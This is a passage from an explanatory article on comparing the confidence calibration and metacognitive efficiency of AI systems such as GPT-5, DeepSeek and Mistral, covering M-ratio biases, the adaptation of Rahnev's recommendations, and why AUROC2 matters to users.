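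| Confidence model | GPT-5's expected M-ratio with DeepSeek's noise |
|---|---|
| Redrawn evidence, as the M-ratio assumes | 0.71 |
| Noise in proportion to the evidence's own noise | 0.72 |
| Lognormal noise in the confidence criteria | 0.71 |
| Noise in the reported probability, as in Guggenmos's simulation | 0.78 |
| Noise of a fixed size, while the evidence gets cleaner | 0.42 |

GPT-5's measured M-ratio was 0.83, higher than all five values. If the noise has a fixed size, GPT-5 monitors itself far better than DeepSeek, and the measured gap of 0.12 greatly understates its advantage. But if the noise is in the reported probability, skill accounts for about two thirds of the gap. The remaining 0.05 is no larger than the typical chance error in the difference between the two scores. The result therefore leans towards GPT-5, but the two systems may monitor themselves equally well.

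The confidence criteria matter as much as the choice of confidence model. Suppose the noise is again in the reported probability, but GPT-5 gives a high rating only when it reports a chance above about 94%. Its expected M-ratio then falls from 0.78 to 0.53. So the bias can favour either system under the same confidence model, depending on how the stronger one uses the scale. The full check should therefore copy each system's real rating frequencies instead of assuming a convenient cut-off.

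Real sentences also differ in difficulty, which can raise the two systems' M-ratios by different amounts. A researcher could simulate this by giving the sentences a range of d′ values, but the size of that range would be partly a guess. Guggenmos also warns that any simulation result may depend on the chosen model. If two models fit the ratings equally well but lead to different conclusions about the gap, the researcher should report both results and leave the question open.

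The check could also provide a better band for deciding whether a difference matters. A fixed band of 5% is the same whatever the systems' skill. If two systems with these skill levels could differ by 0.08 while monitoring themselves equally well, a difference of 0.06 should not count as evidence that one monitors itself better, no matter how many trials were run.

### Rahnev's advice, adapted for AI systems

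Rahnev's comparison of 17 measures ends with recommendations for researchers who test people. Most also make sense for AI systems, but the ones about difficulty and the number of trials need changing.

| Advice for testing people | For comparing AI systems |
|---|---|
| Use fairly easy tasks, ideally with a d′ above 1 | Keep the weaker system's d′ above 1, and make sure the stronger one still makes several hundred errors |
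| Use a single difficulty level if possible | Usually impossible with written questions, so compare the systems within bands of similar difficulty |
| Collect at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 to compare individuals | Collect thousands, and choose the number from the precision the comparison needs |
| Use several measures, with the M-ratio as a good default | Keep, but report AUROC2 as well, because users see the ratings and not the efficiency |
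| If skill or bias could explain a result, repeat the analysis with meta-noise or meta-uncertainty | Keep, and add a simulation when the difference in skill is large |
| Don't correct for skill by subtraction | Keep |

The missing-word task follows the adapted advice on difficulty fairly well. The weaker systems' d′ was about 1.25, and GPT-5 still made nearly 800 errors in 10,000 trials. When the gap in skill is even wider, there may be no set of questions that suits both systems. The researcher could compare each system with a third of intermediate skill, using different questions for each pair, though the errors in the two comparisons would add up.

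Four hundred trials would be far too few for these systems. With 10,000 trials, the 95% interval for GPT-5's M-ratio on the missing-word task ran from 0.78 to 0.88. With 400, it would be about five times as wide, from roughly 0.57 to 1.09. Rahnev's figure of 400 is meant for studies that compare many people, where errors in individual scores partly average out, but a comparison of two AI systems depends on only two scores.

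The same task also illustrates why Rahnev advises against subtracting d′ from meta-d′. The difference is −0.49 for GPT-5, −0.37 for DeepSeek and −0.38 for Mistral, so GPT-5 ranks last on this measure but first on the M-ratio. GPT-5's last place is unsurprising, because in people the difference falls steeply as skill rises.

When performance is too low for a stable ratio, Rahnev suggests using both a difference score and an uncorrected measure such as AUROC2. Skill biases the two in opposite directions, so a result that appears in both is more convincing. On the missing-word task, GPT-5 had the highest AUROC2 but the lowest difference score. The two measures therefore cannot settle the comparison, even though GPT-5 has the highest M-ratio.

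Researchers should not apply Rahnev's rule for excluding people with extreme accuracy or nearly constant responses to AI systems unchanged. Excluding a few people hardly affects the average of a large group, but excluding an AI system removes one of the systems the researcher wants to compare. All three systems were close to the upper accuracy limit of 95% on the sentiment task, and Mistral probably exceeded the limit on repeated ratings on the missing-word task. The researcher could keep such a system in the results, mark its M-ratio as unreliable, and test it again with harder questions or a different confidence scale.

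GPT-5 gave the lowest confidence rating on only one trial in each of the speech-or-writing and missing-word tasks, and Servajean and Servajean left these two ratings out of their plot of accuracy by confidence level. Accuracy at a rarely used rating can be almost meaningless, so a comparison should report how often each system used each rating. On sentiment, DeepSeek and Mistral gave the lowest rating on fewer than 2% of trials, and were right less than half of the time when they did. Servajean and Servajean explain that some combinations of response and confidence criteria can produce this. For example, if a system requires strong evidence to answer "positive", it will answer "negative" to some sentences even though the evidence slightly favours "positive". Those answers will usually be wrong, so a low rating gives the user correct information.

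### Why the less efficient system can be more useful

A user who relies on a system wants to know which answers to check and how many errors will remain afterwards. Suppose a strong system has a d′ of 3 and an M-ratio of 0.6, and a weak one has a d′ of 1 and an M-ratio of 0.9. Each answers 1,000 questions, and the user has time to check the 200 answers with the lowest confidence. The table assumes a neutral response criterion, a fine confidence scale, and ratings that follow the meta-d′ equations.

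| | Strong system, M-ratio 0.6 | Weak system, M-ratio 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | 67 | 309 |
| Errors found in 200 checks | 35 | 90 |
| Share of errors found | 52% | 29% |
| Errors left | 32 | 219 |
| AUROC2 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The strong system wastes more of its evidence, but its ratings still separate right answers from wrong ones better. Checking each system's 200 least confident answers finds more than half of the strong system's errors but less than a third of the weak system's. The user finds more errors per check with the weak system, but only because it makes so many. Checking 200 of the weak system's answers at random would find about 62 errors, so its ratings raise the number found by less than 50%. The strong system's ratings raise the number from about 13 to 35.

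Systems with equal M-ratios can also differ greatly in how useful their confidence ratings are. DeepSeek on sentiment and Mistral on the missing-word task both had an M-ratio of 0.69, but their AUROC2 scores were 0.80 and 0.55. Mistral's ratings were barely better than chance at picking out its errors on that task, so a user would learn almost nothing from them. This was partly because its skill was low and partly because it gave nearly all its answers the same rating. The M-ratio does not reflect either problem, because the calculation adjusts for skill and allows for an extreme confidence criterion.

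Efficiency is more useful to a developer. The strong system in the table has a meta-d′ of 1.8. If its ratings used all the evidence behind its answers, its meta-d′ would be 3, and its AUROC2 would rise from 0.77 to 0.90 without any improvement in its answers. The weak system has little to gain from better ratings unless it also becomes more skilled. The M-ratio can therefore help a developer decide whether to improve a system's answers or its confidence ratings, provided that a low score doesn't come mainly from one of the biases described earlier.

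A system that acts without human supervision also has to use its uncertainty when choosing what to do. Servajean and Servajean tested a simple form of this with their risk warnings. A sensible system would require stronger evidence before giving the risky answer, which would move its response criterion. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's criterion moved from −0.03 to −1.43 with one warning and to 0.77 with the other. DeepSeek's moved from 0.36 to 0.83 with the second warning but only to 0.39 with the first. Neither AUROC2 nor the M-ratio measures this ability, because a system could give very informative ratings when asked and still ignore its doubts when it acts.
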